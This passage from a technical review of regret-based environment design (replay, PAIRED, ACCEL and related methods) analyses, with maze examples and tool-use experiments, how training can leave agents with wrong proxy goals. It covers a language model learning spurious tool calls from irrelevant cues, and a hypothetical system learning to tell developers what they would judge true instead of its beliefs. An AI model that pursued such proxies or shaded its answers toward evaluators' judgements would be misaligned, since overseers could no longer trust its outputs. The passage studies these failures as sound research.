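The adversary calculates regret from whatever reward the designer wrote, so it can also amplify a mistake in that reward. Suppose the maze program wrongly gives the reward at the corner whenever the cheese is somewhere else. If such mazes are rare, the error hardly affects a mouse trained on randomly sampled mazes. But a mouse that goes to the cheese has a regret of about 0.98 in them, so a regret-maximising adversary would choose them constantly and train the mouse to prefer the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true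 goal as uncertain in rare levels and look for ways to encourage safe behaviour there.

In some tasks the designer cannot check the reward in the levels that matter. Friedl and colleagues imagine an AI system that answers questions about the weather from instrument readings. The developers see the same readings but have no measurement of sunshine, so they cannot check the system's answers about it. The system might learn to report its beliefs, as the developers want, or to give the answers they would judge true.

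The episodes that would tell these two goals apart are those in which the developers' judgement differs from what the system believes. If the developers are wrong in such an episode, their feedback rewards the wrong answer. An honest system would then have high regret, and an adversary that found these episodes would make the system less honest. (This consequence for environment design is an inference from the example.)

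### Shortcuts that cost no reward

A reward can also be correct about the outcome and still leave out something the designer cares about. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual ones that benefit from a search, and the other half were maths problems that benefit from Python.

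In each run, the researchers added an irrelevant cue to the factual questions and left the maths problems unchanged. One cue was a line that looked like a source label from a web index. After training, they gave the model new maths problems from GSM8K and the harder DeepMath, each with and without the cue.

| Cue | Maths test | Searches, without → with cue | Correct answers, without → with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
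| Web-index label | GSM8K | 0.9% → 40.1% | 84.4% → 83.0% |
| Web-index label | DeepMath | 2.7% → 22.6% | 54.0% → 53.4% |
| "Reference" tag | GSM8K | 1.2% → 21.3% | 89.2% → 86.4% |
| "Reference" tag | DeepMath | 1.8% → 9.5% | 57.8% → 56.4% |
| Instruction to put the answer in tags | GSM8K | 0.0% → 9.5% | 93.4% → 81.6% |
| Instruction to put the answer in tags | DeepMath | 1.7% → 23.4% | 57.4% → 48.8% |

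The largest rise in searches was 39.2 percentage points. In models trained without a cue, adding one at test time changed the search rate by less than two points. The reverse set-up, with code-like cues on the maths problems, produced no comparable rise in needless Python calls. The model had learned to search well during training but had barely improved at maths. Code-like cues on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. The shortcut seems to need both a tool the model can already use and a cue whose meaning suits that tool.

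Yang and colleagues did not train with a regret-seeking generator, so its behavior here is inferred from their figures. Each question, with or without the cue, would be a level. Adding the web-index label to a GSM8K problem lowers the expected reward by only about 0.014. A problem that the model usually gets wrong, but could learn to solve, has far more regret, so the generator would choose it first. If a needless search does not lower the reward at all, it adds no regret and the generator cannot find it. The theorem still holds in that case, but the model can be close to optimal while searching needlessly, because the reward does not cover the choice of tool.

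This reasoning fits the web-index label best. The instruction about answer tags lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 11.8 points, a loss that a generator could detect. Searches rose by only 9.5 points, so they probably do not account for the whole loss.

In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues varied how often the answer-tag instruction accompanied factual questions rather than maths problems. When at least 80% of the questions with the instruction were factual, the instruction raised needless searches by 8 to 22 points. At 70% the effect vanished, and at lower shares it was about 2 points or less. So practice on maths problems that carry the cue may be enough to break the association, even without a penalty for searching. It is unclear whether this would also work for the web-index label, and regret would reward a generator little for adding such problems there. Each result comes from a single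 training run.

Needless tool calls can also increase without a planted cue. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) trained a model of the same size and family on maths problems, rewarding only the final answer. On competition problems, the model's tool calls rose from 2.2 rounds to 6.8.

Yang and colleagues removed the effect by changing the reward. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary, and every unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5. Searches on maths problems fell to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue. On problems with the cue, accuracy was higher with the penalty than without it in all six comparisons. Under this reward, a needless search would also count as regret, but the penalty worked without a generator. It worked even when training included no maths problems with the cue, perhaps because it made the model less inclined to search in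 general. The judge didn't need to know about the cue, but someone still had to recognise that needless searches matter and write that into the reward.

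## Replaying levels the agent does badly on

An exact adversary would have to consider every maze the program can build to find the one with the highest regret. A generator can use less computation by drawing mazes at random and replaying the ones in which the mouse did badly. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced this method to help agents learn faster and cope better with new levels. The method requires a way to load the same level again, for instance from the random number that produced it, but no control over how levels are made.

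### The loop

In the version for an unlimited supply of levels, each episode goes as follows:

1. Decide at random, with a fixed probability called the replay rate, whether to replay an old level or draw a new one.
2. For a replay, pick a level from the level buffer, a store of fixed size. Otherwise draw a level from the original distribution.
3. Let the current policy act in the level, and update the policy on the result.
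4. Score the level by how much the agent could still learn there.
5. After a replay, overwrite the level's old score. A new level enters the buffer if there is room or if it scores higher than the level it would displace.

Replaying a level means that the mouse plays it again with its current policy, rather than learning from recordings of its old moves. According to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), in practice a program handles many levels at once.

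The original score was the average size of the agent's errors in predicting its own return. Later versions estimate regret instead. Those estimates can be wrong, but the examples below assume that the score equals the true regret.

### Which level comes back

The buffer holds a score for each level and the time when the agent last played it. The probability of replaying level i combines the two:

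P(i) = (1 − ρ) × (1/rankᵢ)^(1/τ) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/τ) + ρ × (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ)

The level with the highest score has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. A lower temperature τ makes replay favour the top of the ranking more strongly. In a buffer of four levels, τ = 1 gives the top level 48% of the score-based probability and the bottom level 12%. With τ = 0.1, the top level gets 99.9%.

The other term measures staleness. Here c is the number of episodes so far and Cᵢ is the value of c when the agent last played level i, so a level is more likely to be replayed the longer the agent has gone without playing it. Scores go out of date because they are measured on the agent's policy at the time, which keeps changing. The coefficient ρ sets the share of replays used to check old scores.

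Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel tested the method on 16 video games, with 200 training levels for each. Return on new levels was 28% higher on average than with uniform sampling, and the improvement was statistically significant in 10 of the games. Replaying levels by only one of the formula's two terms, score or staleness, did considerably worse than uniform sampling. The test levels came from the same generators as the training levels, as in the original CoinRun benchmark, so an agent that had learned the wrong goal would not have been detected. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses the formula to choose levels from its own buffer.

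### Training only on replayed levels

The original loop updates the policy on new levels as well as replayed ones. Even if the buffer contains only disambiguating mazes, with a replay rate of one in three, two thirds of the mouse's training still comes from the original distribution, so the played fraction q can't rise much above a third.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a robust version that removed this dilution by training the policy only on replayed levels. The agent still plays each new level, but only to score it. The paper also replaced the original score with estimates of regret, because favouring levels with large prediction errors can favour policies whose results vary widely.

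Their argument treats training as a game between an agent and two teachers. With probability p, a regret-maximising teacher picks the level, and with probability 1 − p, a teacher picks one at random. At a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, the agent's worst-case regret exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most

2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and p is 0.95, the excess is at most 0.1. With p at one third, the bound is 1.33, which rules nothing out. Training only on replayed levels corresponds to p = 1, and the excess disappears.

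Jiang, Dennis and colleagues constructed a small game to show that training on random levels can do harm. The agent cannot tell which level it is in. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret does well in two difficult levels and earns nothing in the others. An agent that also trains on random levels gives up some return in the difficult ones to earn a little everywhere else. When p is one half and returns range from 0 to 1, its worst-case regret can approach 0.75, although 0.5 is achievable.

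The mouse doesn't face this trade-off because it sees the whole maze. At an exact equilibrium, it would have zero regret for any p above 0. But real training leaves an error ε, and the earlier bound for random sampling applies with p in place of α, so average regret in the regret-maximising teacher's levels can be as high as ε/p. At a replay rate of one third, training on new levels as well as replayed ones would triple the regret possible with the same error.

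The robust version learns from less data because it discards the experience from new levels after scoring them. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues trained agents on random tracks in a car-racing simulator and tested them on copies of 20 Formula One circuits. At a replay rate of 0.5, the robust version outperformed the original with half as many policy updates. In mazes, it did significantly better after equal numbers of updates. The theory describes only the equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will reach it.

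### One maze in the buffer

Suppose the mouse has learned to run to the corner and stay there, and α is 0.001. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' setup, the program switches at random between generate cycles, which draw and score 256 new mazes, and replay cycles, which train the mouse on 256 mazes from the buffer. Roughly one generate cycle in four includes a maze with the cheese outside the corner. Say one of these cycles draws the maze from the earlier example, where the cheese is 20 steps from the mouse.

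In the scoring step, the mouse runs to the corner and waits there until time runs out. The maze's regret is 0.981, while most of the others in the batch score close to 0. The policy doesn't change, because this is a generate cycle.

When the buffer is full, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues take the level with the lowest replay probability and replace it only if the new level has a higher score. With τ at 0.1 and thousands of levels, score rank adds almost nothing to replay probability below about the top three, so which level is lowest depends mostly on staleness. It is usually one the agent has just played, not necessarily the one with the lowest score. If it is an ordinary maze with a score near 0, the new maze replaces it.

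The maze now ranks near the top, so the mouse replays it, and this time the policy learns from the result. If the mouse again waits in the corner, it gets no reward to learn from, but the score stays high and the mouse keeps replaying the maze. Eventually, random variation in its moves may take it to the cheese. Under random sampling, the mouse would have had one attempt at this maze.

Once the mouse reliably reaches the cheese, regret falls to nearly 0 and the maze drops in rank. It stays in the buffer until it is considered for removal and a new maze has a higher score.

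The same maze would be less likely to stay in the buffer at the start of training. A beginner misses the cheese in almost every maze, so an ordinary maze with the cheese five steps away has a regret of 0.996, higher than the disambiguating maze's 0.981. The buffer may therefore discard the disambiguating maze. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes a similar weakness in part of its own method, which also uses a buffer of fixed size. While most entries have high regret, a steady inflow of new levels can push out ones that the agent has barely practised. The method begins with random exploration and switches to regret-based selection later.

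### How many disambiguating levels a run draws

The hyperparameters of Abdel Sadek and colleagues determine how many mazes the generator draws, and so how rare a disambiguating level can be before the generator is likely to miss it. A replay cycle takes 32,768 steps, as many as a round of domain randomization. A run's 200 million steps include only those used to update the policy, so a run has about 6,100 replay cycles. The replay rate is 0.33, so there are two generate cycles for every replay cycle, or about 12,200 in all. Each generate cycle draws 256 mazes, which makes about 3.1 million per run, twice as many as domain randomization draws in a run of the same nominal length.

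If the generator draws n levels, the probability that none is disambiguating is

(1 − α)ⁿ ≈ e^(−αn)

For a 95% chance of drawing at least one disambiguating level, n must be about 3/α. The number of disambiguating levels drawn also limits their share of the buffer, which holds 4,096 levels. The last column below gives their expected share at the end of a run if the buffer keeps every one. The bottom two rows extend the calculation below the range the researchers tested.

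| α | Expected number drawn | Chance of drawing none | Share of the buffer if all stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 31,000 | Negligible | 100% |
| 0.001 | 3,100 | Negligible | 76% |
| 0.0001 | 310 | Negligible | 7.6% |
| 0.00001 | 31 | Less than one in a trillion | 0.8% |
| 0.000001 | 3 | 4% | 0.08% |
| 0.0000001 | 0.3 | 73% | 0.008% |

(Unsolvable mazes reduce the numbers drawn by about 7%, so 31 becomes 29.)

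At an α of 0.00001, then, the generator is practically certain to draw some disambiguating mazes. The first arrives after about 100,000 draws on average, only about 3% of the way through the mouse's training.

Storage alone can raise q far above α. Suppose the buffer keeps all 31 of these mazes as they arrive and replays its contents equally often. It then holds about 16 of them on average, which is 0.4% of its capacity and some 380 times α. The mouse would meet a disambiguating maze in about 6,000 of the run's 1.6 million plays, compared with about 16 under domain randomization. But those 6,000 plays would involve only 31 different mazes, and 0.4% is still far below the roughly 10% that domain randomization needed in Cheese in the Corner.

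Ranking can raise q further, but how far depends on whether a batch can include the same maze more than once. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set both τ and ρ to 0.1. With these values, if repeats are allowed and the program draws each of the 256 mazes independently, about 230 of the draws go to the top-ranked maze. If that maze is disambiguating, q would be about 90% for that batch. If repeats are not allowed, the program chooses nearly every maze after the top one by staleness, and q stays close to the share of disambiguating mazes in the buffer.

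### What replay achieved

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the robust version and measured q as the share of disambiguating levels among those sampled from the buffer, averaged over training. They scored levels using either the exact best return, calculated by a maze-solving program, or an estimate of it, the highest return the agent had achieved in the level. With the exact return, q was above α in all three environments. With the estimate, it was above α in both cheese environments but not in Keys and Chests, where the agent rarely discovers by chance how much it could earn.

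The increase in q hardly changed with the number of channels showing the dish, probably because missing the cheese results in the same regret however the mouse perceives the dish.

In Cheese in the Corner, at an α of 1%, replay with either score produced mice that went to the cheese, whereas domain randomization had failed. As α fell, q fell too, and replay eventually failed. Replay with the estimated score was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall.

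Replay uses more computation. For every replay cycle, the program simulates two generate cycles that don't count towards the 200 million steps, so the total is about 600 million. A run in either cheese environment took about 80 minutes with a regret-based method and 40 with domain randomization. The extra simulation probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, since much longer runs of domain randomization still fell short in Cheese on a Dish.

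Even when the generator has almost certainly drawn some disambiguating mazes, replay may fail because q is low or because the replayed mazes lack variety. A mouse that plays the same 31 mazes thousands of times could memorise a route through each and still run to the corner in any other maze. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel saw signs of a similar problem in a game where the agent has to find keys and unlock doors. Smaller buffers led to worse results on new levels, and with only 500 levels, replay lost its advantage over uniform sampling. In another game, where the agent has to find a way through up to four rooms, buffer size made little difference. Neither game had a proxy goal, so the comparison with the mouse is only suggestive.

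### When the cheese moves only a little

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried replay in the experiment that confined the cheese during training to a square of c by c cells around the corner. Domain randomization had done poorly in this experiment at every value of c. The tests after training always used cheese placed anywhere.

The regret-based methods, including replay, raised the share of training mazes that came from the restricted generator, and in some cases this was enough for the mouse to find cheese anywhere in the maze. So a mouse can learn the intended goal from examples that cover only part of the maze, if it trains on enough of them.

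The results were mixed, and the way regret varies across these mazes may be the reason. A mouse that waits in the corner loses the full reward whether the cheese is two cells away or on the far side of the maze, so replay can easily pick out mazes where the cheese is near the corner. But the mouse can also do well in these mazes by running to the corner first and then searching nearby. If c is 3 and no walls get in the way, the cheese is at most four steps from the corner, so the detour adds at most eight steps and regret is no more than about 0.008. Once the mouse has learned this habit, every maze available to the generator has low regret, and replay has little left to correct. The generator never draws the mazes with distant cheese that would expose the mistake.

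Jiang, Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that replay methods are "completely dependent on the quality of levels proposed by the generator". They expect random search to become less effective in more complex environments, where useful levels may be a much smaller share of those the generator can produce. At α = 0, all 3.1 million draws have the cheese in the corner, so even with a larger buffer or an exact score, replay cannot select a level with the cheese elsewhere.

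## Building new levels: PAIRED and level editing

Replay relies on the original distribution to produce a maze with the cheese outside the corner, but a generator that builds or alters mazes can create one directly if it can move the cheese.

### Two agents and a builder

Dennis and colleagues proposed such a generator along with the minimax regret objective. Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains three neural networks together. An adversary builds the levels. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to train. The antagonist is another agent learning the same task, and its return stands in for the best possible return, which the method has no way to calculate. The estimated regret in a level θ is the difference between the two agents' returns:

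Ĝ(θ) = V(π_A; θ) − V(π_P; θ)

Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The adversary builds a level.
2. Both agents play it several times.
3. The program subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's highest return.
4. Each network learns from this number. The adversary and the antagonist receive it as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

Each agent controls only its own return, so both rewards favour earning more in the level, but the other agent's fluctuating results add noise to each reward. When Dennis and colleagues gave both agents the ordinary reward instead, the agents learned to solve longer mazes. In both cases, the adversary's reward was the estimated regret.

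The test mazes were grids of 13 by 13 cells, and the agent had to find a goal square while seeing only a small area around itself. The adversary placed one object at a time, first the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 walls. Its mazes began with short routes and few walls and became more complex as the agents improved.

Dennis and colleagues then tested the trained agents in hand-designed mazes, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. In Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents trained against a return-minimising adversary and 0% for agents trained on random mazes. In Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and the others never did.

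These results depended on how the adversary placed objects. In another version, it moved through the grid cell by cell and chose what to put in each. The mazes that agents could solve then had an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained adversary of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes, where neither agent earns any reward and the estimated regret is always 0.

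Adversaries that learn to build levels have remained hard to train. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang et al., 2022) attributes this to sparse rewards, since the adversary makes dozens of choices before it receives a reward. Replay, which has no adversary to train, has generally done better.

### When both agents have the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test PAIRED, so its behaviour with a proxy goal is inferred here from its definition. In the maze with the cheese 20 steps away, suppose each agent either goes straight to the cheese or runs to the corner and stays there.

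| Protagonist goes to | Antagonist goes to | Protagonist's true regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | Cheese | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Corner | Corner | 0.981 | 0 |
| Cheese | Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese | Corner | 0 | −0.981 |

PAIRED works as intended if the protagonist has the wrong goal and the antagonist does not. If both agents have the wrong goal, the regret estimate is the same as in a maze that both have mastered, so the adversary gets no reward for moving the cheese.

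Training could settle in a state where the adversary builds only mazes with the cheese in the corner, and both agents run to the corner in every maze. Neither agent can earn more in those mazes by changing its policy. The adversary can't earn more either, because if it moves the cheese, both agents miss it and the estimated regret stays at 0. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the protagonist would miss the cheese almost anywhere else.

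Dennis and colleagues' guarantee has a further condition that rules this case out. They prove that the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy if the three networks are at a Nash equilibrium and the adversary and antagonist could not gain by changing strategy together. Here they could gain, because the estimated regret would rise to about 0.98 if the adversary moved the cheese and the antagonist went to it. Without the condition on joint changes, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level, which is also true when both mice ignore the cheese.

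Chance may break the deadlock. Suppose the adversary builds a maze with the cheese elsewhere, each mouse reaches it by chance in 1% of attempts, and each makes ten attempts. The antagonist succeeds at least once about 9.6% of the time, so the estimated regret averages about 0.08. This is far below the true regret of 0.97 but higher than the estimate for a maze where both mice always reach the cheese. The adversary therefore has a weak incentive to build more mazes of this kind. If the antagonist learns from them before the protagonist does, the estimate rises towards 0.98 and the incentive becomes strong.

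The two agents may well share a proxy. They have the same network design and train in the same levels with the same algorithm, so an inductive bias towards the dish, for example, would affect both. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that cloning behaviour between the antagonist and the protagonist has improved methods of this type. Cloning would presumably also make the agents' goals more alike.

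The problem was unlikely to arise in Dennis and colleagues' mazes, because an untrained adversary could put the goal in any of 169 cells. The risk is greater when the adversary starts out placing the cheese mostly in the corner, or when both agents start as copies of a network that already has the wrong goal.

Estimating regret from a population of agents offers some protection. Dennis and colleagues tried a version that takes the best return in the population minus the population's average. If one mouse in five goes to the cheese and the others run to the corner, the estimate is about 0.78, so a single exception gives the adversary a strong signal. In their mazes, however, this version did worse than ordinary PAIRED. They suspect this was because the adversary could no longer coordinate with a fixed antagonist.

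### Editing levels from the buffer

Parker-Holder and colleagues make small random changes to levels in the replay buffer instead of training a builder. Their method, ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), adds a step to the replay loop. After the agent trains on a replayed level, the program edits a copy of it and lets the agent play the copy without learning from it. If the estimated regret is high enough, the copy enters the buffer, where the program can later replay and edit it.

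The method relies on the assumption that levels only a few edits apart have similar regret. Editing one high-regret level can then produce many others that random sampling might take a long time to find.

In Parker-Holder and colleagues' maze experiments, ACCEL started from empty rooms and edited them by adding or removing walls and moving the goal square. On hand-designed test mazes, ACCEL agents came close to a perfect success rate on the paper's aggregate measure, while agents trained with replay alone stayed below 80%. In mazes of 51 by 51 cells, far larger than any in training, ACCEL agents succeeded 53% of the time and replay-only agents 25%, while the other methods failed.

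The advantage was larger for a simulated two-legged robot walking over stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. ACCEL reached close to 75% of the best possible performance, almost three times as much as replay did. Parker-Holder and colleagues also added editing to ordinary replay, to separate the effect of editing from that of starting with simple levels. Editing helped in both environments, but starting with simple levels mattered more for the robot.

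All these experiments tested capability. The maze agents had to reach a goal square in unfamiliar surroundings, and the training levels contained no deliberately planted proxy.

### Four ways to edit a maze

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested ACCEL on goals, using four rules for editing mazes. Each edited maze comes from 12 elementary edits made in sequence. Most of these add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting cell, and leave the cheese where it was. The rules differ in whether, and how often, an edit can move the cheese.

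The identity rule never moves the cheese. The constant rule ends each sequence of edits by redrawing the cheese's position from the original distribution, which puts it in a random cell with probability α and in the corner otherwise. Under the binomial rule, each of the 12 edits has a one-in-twelve chance of redrawing the position this way, so about 35% of sequences contain no such edit. The unrestricted rule ends every sequence by putting the cheese in a random cell, whatever the value of α.

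The table gives the approximate chance that an edited maze has the cheese outside the corner.

| Edit rule | If the cheese was in the corner | If the cheese was elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0 | 1 |
| Constant | α | α |
| Binomial | 0.65α | 0.35 + 0.65α |
| Unrestricted | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

The identity rule can't produce the first disambiguating maze, but once the generator has drawn one, every edited copy also has the cheese outside the corner. The smoothness assumption suits these edits because a mouse that waits in the corner has a regret of about 0.98 however the walls are arranged, unless they seal off the cheese.

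Copies of a single disambiguating maze could fill the program's buffer of 4,096 levels in roughly 192 replay cycles, out of about 6,100 in a run. This assumes that the program works through the buffer in batches of 256, so that each level comes up once every 16 cycles. It also assumes that every disambiguating maze produces one copy each time and that all the copies stay in the buffer. The number of these mazes then doubles every 16 cycles and reaches 4,096 after 12 doublings. With the binomial rule, the number grows by about 35% every 16 cycles, so filling the buffer takes around 440 cycles.

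Under the constant rule, an edited copy of a rare disambiguating maze nearly always has its cheese back in the corner, so editing produces disambiguating mazes at the same rate as drawing new mazes. In these experiments, ACCEL drew about 1.6 million new mazes per run and edited about as many. Together these would supply about as many disambiguating mazes as the 3.1 million draws of ordinary replay.

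The results fit this account. The identity rule prevented misgeneralization better than the constant rule, and the binomial rule fell between the two. Abdel Sadek and colleagues left out the constant rule in two of the six combinations of environment and regret estimate. With exact regret scores, ACCEL under the identity rule was robust in all three environments at every positive α they tested, down to 0.00001.

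At that value, the generator draws only about 16 disambiguating mazes per run. The identity rule never moves the cheese, so in the edited copies in Cheese in the Corner it can appear in at most about 16 places outside the corner. But the walls and the starting cell change with every copy, so the mouse can't rely on a few memorised routes, as it might with replay alone. This variety may explain why so few disambiguating mazes from the generator were enough.

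Editing did not help everywhere. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it had to estimate the best possible return.

### Putting the cheese within reach

At α = 0, the identity, constant and binomial rules never produce a maze with the cheese outside the corner, but the unrestricted rule produces such mazes right after the first replay cycle, when the program edits 256 mazes and puts the cheese in a random cell in each. A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret in most of these, so those mazes stay in the buffer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that this rule filled the buffer with disambiguating levels and prevented misgeneralization at α = 0, with both ways of scoring regret.

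But the designer had already allowed the editor to move the cheese and made every sequence of edits do so. Anyone who can write that edit can also write a maze generator that puts the cheese anywhere, and domain randomization would then be enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues included the unrestricted rule as a baseline, to simulate an editor that can explore the level space independently of the training distribution. The experiment shows that selection by regret keeps the useful mazes once an edit has produced them, but it doesn't test whether a generator could identify which feature to change without the designer's help.

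A generator might not need to work that out, because the cheese's position could be one of many editable features. Suppose an editor can change 10,000 features of a level, and each elementary edit changes one at random. Twelve edits would then move the cheese about 0.12% of the time, or roughly 1,900 times in a run. Domain randomization misgeneralized in Cheese in the Corner even when disambiguating mazes were several times as common as that. But the editor would seldom move the cheese back, so it could copy these mazes almost as well as the identity rule does. The designer would have to make the cheese's position editable, but wouldn't need to suspect that it matters.

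This argument assumes that a single edit can expose the wrong goal. For example, moving the cheese out of the corner raises the mouse's regret from 0 to nearly 1. If several features had to change together, and changing only some of them produced no regret, the editor would have no basis for selecting the intermediate levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect generators to find or build rare, high-regret situations more reliably as AI systems become more capable. Recent work has expanded what generators can build, but it has mostly tested capability.

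### Building a level as the agent explores

Mead and colleagues returned to adversaries that learn to build. In their method, DEGen (Dynamic Environment Generation), the agent sees only part of the level at a time, and the adversary builds each part just before the agent first sees it. In earlier methods the adversary finished the whole level first and then received one score for everything it had done. DEGen divides the score among the adversary's actions. If the estimated regret is an average over the agent's T steps of some quantity Gₜ, the reward for one building action is

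r = (1/T) × (the sum of Gₜ from this building action until the next)

The adversary therefore gets feedback while the level is still unfinished, and it doesn't waste effort on areas that the agent never visits.

In ordinary mazes DEGen did about as well as replay, while an adversary that built the whole maze in advance did far worse than every other method. Mead and colleagues then added a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the only way to the goal. Like disambiguating levels, these mazes are rare and teach the agent something the others don't. DEGen outperformed all the other methods on this task, and its lead grew when the training mazes were enlarged from 13 by 13 cells to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21. Training with DEGen took about four times as long as with replay or ACCEL.

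Mead and colleagues tested only capability. An agent that ignores the key lacks a skill, and they did not train agents with a proxy goal. Their results do support the concern that random search misses important levels more often as the level space grows.

In the cheese problem, DEGen's adversary would lose its advantage because the mouse in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments sees the whole map from the start, so the adversary would have to build everything at once. If the mouse saw only its surroundings, the adversary could wait until the mouse had chosen a direction and then put the cheese somewhere else. Even a mouse with the right goal would have regret in such a maze, because it had no way of knowing where to look. Separately, the regret score that Mead and colleagues recommend is 0 for any level that no agent has yet solved, which could include the mazes that a mouse with the wrong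 goal always fails.

### Designing the task along with the level

The methods described so far keep one task and vary the level. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) varies both. Its method, ATLAS, pairs a grid of rooms with an instruction such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". It represents the instruction as a reward machine, a small diagram of stages where certain events move the agent from one stage to the next. The agent receives this diagram as input, along with its view of the room, and earns a reward of 1 when it completes the last stage.

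When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues combined tasks and levels at random, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable, since a task might involve a red door in a level with no doors. Domain randomization produced agents that solved almost nothing. Versions of replay and ACCEL that stored pairs based on estimated regret did far better, and the solvable share of their buffers rose towards 100%. When tasks were instead chosen to match the objects in each level, 83.4% of pairs were solvable and domain randomization did about as well as the other methods.

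The ACCEL version edits the rooms, the instruction or both. Performance fell significantly when the researchers disabled either type of edit. It also fell by about 40% when each new pair of rooms and instruction differed from its parent by a single edit, and by about 15% when it differed by three. Single edits may often be too small to turn one useful pair into another, which could be a problem when exposing a wrong goal requires changing several features at once.

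Furelos-Blanco and colleagues measured the share of problems that agents solved, including 150 hand-designed ones, but did not test whether the agents had learned a proxy goal. Still, the rise in the share of solvable training problems from 2.7% to nearly 100% shows that selection by regret can make a rare type of problem common. Solvability is an easier case than goals because an unsolvable pair has no regret for any agent, whereas a disambiguating level has high regret only if the agent is still getting it wrong.

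Changing the task could also expose some wrong goals without moving any objects. Suppose every level has a ball in the corner and a key somewhere else. An agent that always runs to the corner, whatever the instruction, will fail when the task is to reach the key. But an agent that reaches keys correctly and has learned that "go to the ball" means "go to the corner" will pass. The generator must be able to move the ball to expose that mistake.

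### Levels written as code

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses a language model to write levels as Python programs for Craftax, a game of survival, crafting and combat. A program can place terrain, creatures and resources, choose the agent's starting equipment, change rules such as attack damage, and set a goal. The language model starts from an existing level and a record of the agent's performance, writes a description of a new level, and turns it into code. At least a fifth of the agent's training takes place in the original game.

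The main results are about capability. The agent's average return in the game was 17% higher than with the strongest alternative, and it sometimes won late-game fights that agents trained with earlier methods never did.

The method ran into a problem that resembles goal misgeneralization. Craftax rewards simple achievements such as eating and collecting materials, and agents pursued these instead of the goal that the language model had set for the level. The language model then could not distinguish levels that were too hard from levels where the agent was pursuing other rewards. The researchers added a bonus for completing the goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average return in the original game. The problem differs from goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a wrong goal from a correct reward, because here the reward itself favoured the easy achievements.

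An editor that writes code can move a piece of cheese, but whether it does depends on which changes the language model proposes and which levels the program then selects for replay. A language model might detect that the cheese has always been in the corner and write a maze to test what the mouse does when it is elsewhere, even if no designer had listed the cheese's position as a feature to vary. But *Dreaming in Code* ranks levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. A maze that the mouse always fails or always solves scores 0. Even if the language model wrote the right maze, the ranking would give no reason to replay it until the mouse had reached the cheese at least once.

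## Estimating regret when the best possible return is unknown

A generator can produce the right maze and still discard it if it scores the maze wrongly. To calculate regret, the program needs both the current policy's return and the best possible return. It can measure the current policy's return by letting the mouse play, but to find the best possible return it has to solve the maze, which the mouse is still learning to do.

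### Solving the level

Abdel Sadek and colleagues could solve their levels because the environments are small. In the cheese mazes, a standard shortest-path algorithm gives the distance to the cheese, and the best return follows from that. Keys and Chests takes more work. The mouse can open at most three chests, so the program lists every order in which it could collect three keys and open three chests, always with a key in hand for the next chest. There are 21,600 such orders. The program adds up the shortest distances along each one and keeps the highest return. The researchers call the resulting score oracle-latest:

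Ĝ(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V̂_latest(π; θ)

Here V̂_latest is the mouse's average return over its latest attempts. Because few tasks come with a solver, the oracle serves as a benchmark that simulates a better estimator than current methods have.

Without a solver, a program could estimate the best possible return in each level by training a separate policy there until it is close to optimal. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method, FARR, that does this with PPO. With a fixed amount of compute, more accurate estimates mean fewer levels. In the cheese maze, replay scores about 3.1 million new mazes in a run. Training for just 100,000 steps in each would take 310 billion steps, over a thousand times as many as the mouse trains on.

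The same paper trains a classifier to predict whether a level is feasible. In the cheese maze, this would nearly be enough to estimate regret. The best return in a solvable maze is between 0.88 and 1, so counting it as 1 would overstate regret by at most 0.12. But the classifier would have to recognise an open route to the cheese even in mazes where the mouse had never taken it.

### Scores based on the agent's own results

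Most methods work from what the agent has already done in a level. The simplest score is max-latest, the practical alternative that Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared with their oracle:

Ĝ(π; θ) = V̂_max(θ) − V̂_latest(π; θ)

V̂_max is the highest return the mouse has ever had in this maze.

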